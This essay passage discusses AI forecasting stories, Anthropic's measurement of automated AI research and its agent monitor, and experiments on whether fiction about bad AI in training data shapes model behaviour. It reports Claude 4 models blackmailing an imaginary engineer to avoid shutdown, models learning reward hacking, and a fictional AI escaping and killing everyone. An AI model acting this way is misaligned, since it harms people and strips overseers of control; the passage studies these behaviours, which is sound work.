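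Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that fiction shouldn't be treated as evidence, partly because a story has to commit to one course of events. *AI 2027* later added a note that 2027 had been its five authors' single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were later, which is hard to convey in a story. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the five, had also rewritten the text to make it more engaging, which may have helped readers remember the date and forget the uncertainty.

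A physicist who writes as titotal attacked the calculations behind the story. One version assumed that each doubling in the length of task an AI can complete takes 10 per cent less time than the doubling before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many fit into 45 months. The curve then soon reaches infinity from almost any starting point, so the AI's initial abilities matter surprisingly little. The forecasters replied that an infinity is less absurd here than it looks, since an AI able to do every task that people can do would have no longest task. That is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't establish when or how sharply.

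Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In it, a company trains an AI called Sable, which escapes, hides, gathers resources and eventually causes everyone's death. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow this plot. They say the ending is easy to predict but the path to it is hard to predict, and they compare this to chess. *Vinge law* makes the same comparison, using Deep Blue.

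As with Deep Blue, the forecast depends on knowing the machine's goal. The story's authors chose Sable's goals, so it can't show that a real machine's goals would conflict with ours. They argue for that in the rest of the book. The story is meant only to answer people who can't imagine how a program without a body could harm anyone, and one imaginable route is enough for that.

*AI 2027* has an advantage over the Sable story and Campbell's stories because readers can compare its dates with what happens. In the story, OpenBrain's research is already 50 percent faster by early 2026. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in the report that AI makes its research significantly faster but, in its view, not yet twice as fast. This is compatible with *AI 2027* so far, but also with stories in which AI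 progress is slower.

### The loop at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent.

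None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at this level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with nobody involved. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary uses "drives", which is stronger than the definition of AL4 supports, since a person still sets the task at that level.

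The index warrants some caution because of how Anthropic made it. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Claude might overrate the contribution of Claude models, or might share their blind spots. A constant bias would not explain the rise from February to August, but a bias that grew as the models changed could.

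The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so a large share of AI-led work doesn't by itself mean a large acceleration. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time at all and the remaining 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. The true gain could be larger because AI speeds up the other tasks as well.

Speeding up one part of a process leaves the slowest remaining part to limit the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic sketched in the same June 2026 paper. In the first, the trend stalls. In the second, AI multiplies what people can do while they keep control of the direction. In the third, AI improves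 itself without them. Anthropic placed itself on the second path.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, thinks research output has already more than doubled. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under a common assumption in economics, if coding counts for half of research and the other half stays the same, eight times the code yields the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times the research. If coding counts for a third, it yields twice the research.

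These figures hold only if the new code is as useful per line as the old. If half of it is padding, the 2.8 figure falls to 2. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him and that Claude checked his mathematics but no human reviewer did. He and Anthropic may both be right, because he estimates how much more a researcher gets done, while a laboratory's overall progress also depends on computing power.

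METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, warned that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The absence of AL5 is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. However, a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 suggested that the feedback was too weak for the acceleration to sustain itself.

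Campbell's central idea, that machines help to build more capable machines, now describes daily work at an AI company. The pace is slower, since F-1 took a day and new versions of Claude come months apart. In the story, Roal guessed and the machines checked his guesses, whereas at Anthropic machines write the code and people check it. Nobody supervised F-2, but an automated monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total.

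### Stories in the training data

Fiction can now affect AI without any researcher having read it. Developers train language models to predict enormous quantities of text, and *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites analyses of open models that found a great deal of fiction in the training data. The paper also notes that engineers value fiction for its rich language but do not know how its effect on a model differs from that of newspapers or Wikipedia.

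Some researchers worry that a model trained on stories and essays about dangerous AI will learn from them how an AI behaves, and then behave that way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy. It cites an experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) led it to reward hack. The paper suggests filtering "AI doom" out of the training text.

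Tice and colleagues tested this by training small language models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with fictional villains such as HAL. A third was trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of specially written documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and a fourth on the same mix but with documents in which they behaved well. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad choice. In one question, which Claude wrote from the Agent-4 passage in *AI 2027*, a story about self-designing machines, the model has to say whether it would make its successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself.

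The table gives the share of bad choices. The specially written documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The last column shows results on the first set after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | First set | Second set | First set, as an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
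| ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents had not covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Random choices would be bad half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance, and the second set shows no increase. After assistant training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only in the last 1 per cent of training, the assistant did worse, at 43 per cent. They trained one model of each kind, all far smaller than commercial systems, and can't fully explain why the timing matters so much.

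This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The added documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots, and the filter removed factual discussion of AI along with the stories. In a separate test, Tice and colleagues used only stories, writing a kindly AI into public-domain novels. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, gets a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the targeted documents, probably because most of a novel is about other things and because the targeted documents closely resembled the test questions. The test didn't examine the effect of evil machines in fiction.

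Anthropic has blamed fiction more directly. In tests during 2025, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an imaginary engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They think it "most likely" learned this behavior from science fiction. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. This supports the idea that Claude was playing a character, but doesn't show where it learned that behavior.

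They then trained a model on new stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories weren't about blackmail, yet the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. A larger set, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The first comparison isolates the effect of fiction, but only fiction with a virtuous AI, and the improvement doesn't show that fiction caused the misbehaviour. Training without stories also worked very well, using conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical problems.

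Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's public explanation, which is broader than science fiction, as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text includes novels, news reports and safety researchers' warnings. The Next Web (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence about the effect of stories because, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge, Anthropic had trained that model on scenarios very similar to the test.

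None of these experiments compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained on stories about evil machines, so they can't show whether such stories make real machines worse. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of fiction as a form, but its 6,000 stories are about people. In one experiment, helpful characters had one habit, such as talking about bees, and dismissive characters had another. The trained assistant picked up the habit of the helpful characters, whose disposition was most like its own. If this also holds for stories about machines, an assistant trained to be kind might learn less from stories about a murderous computer than from stories about a kind one with a single bad habit.
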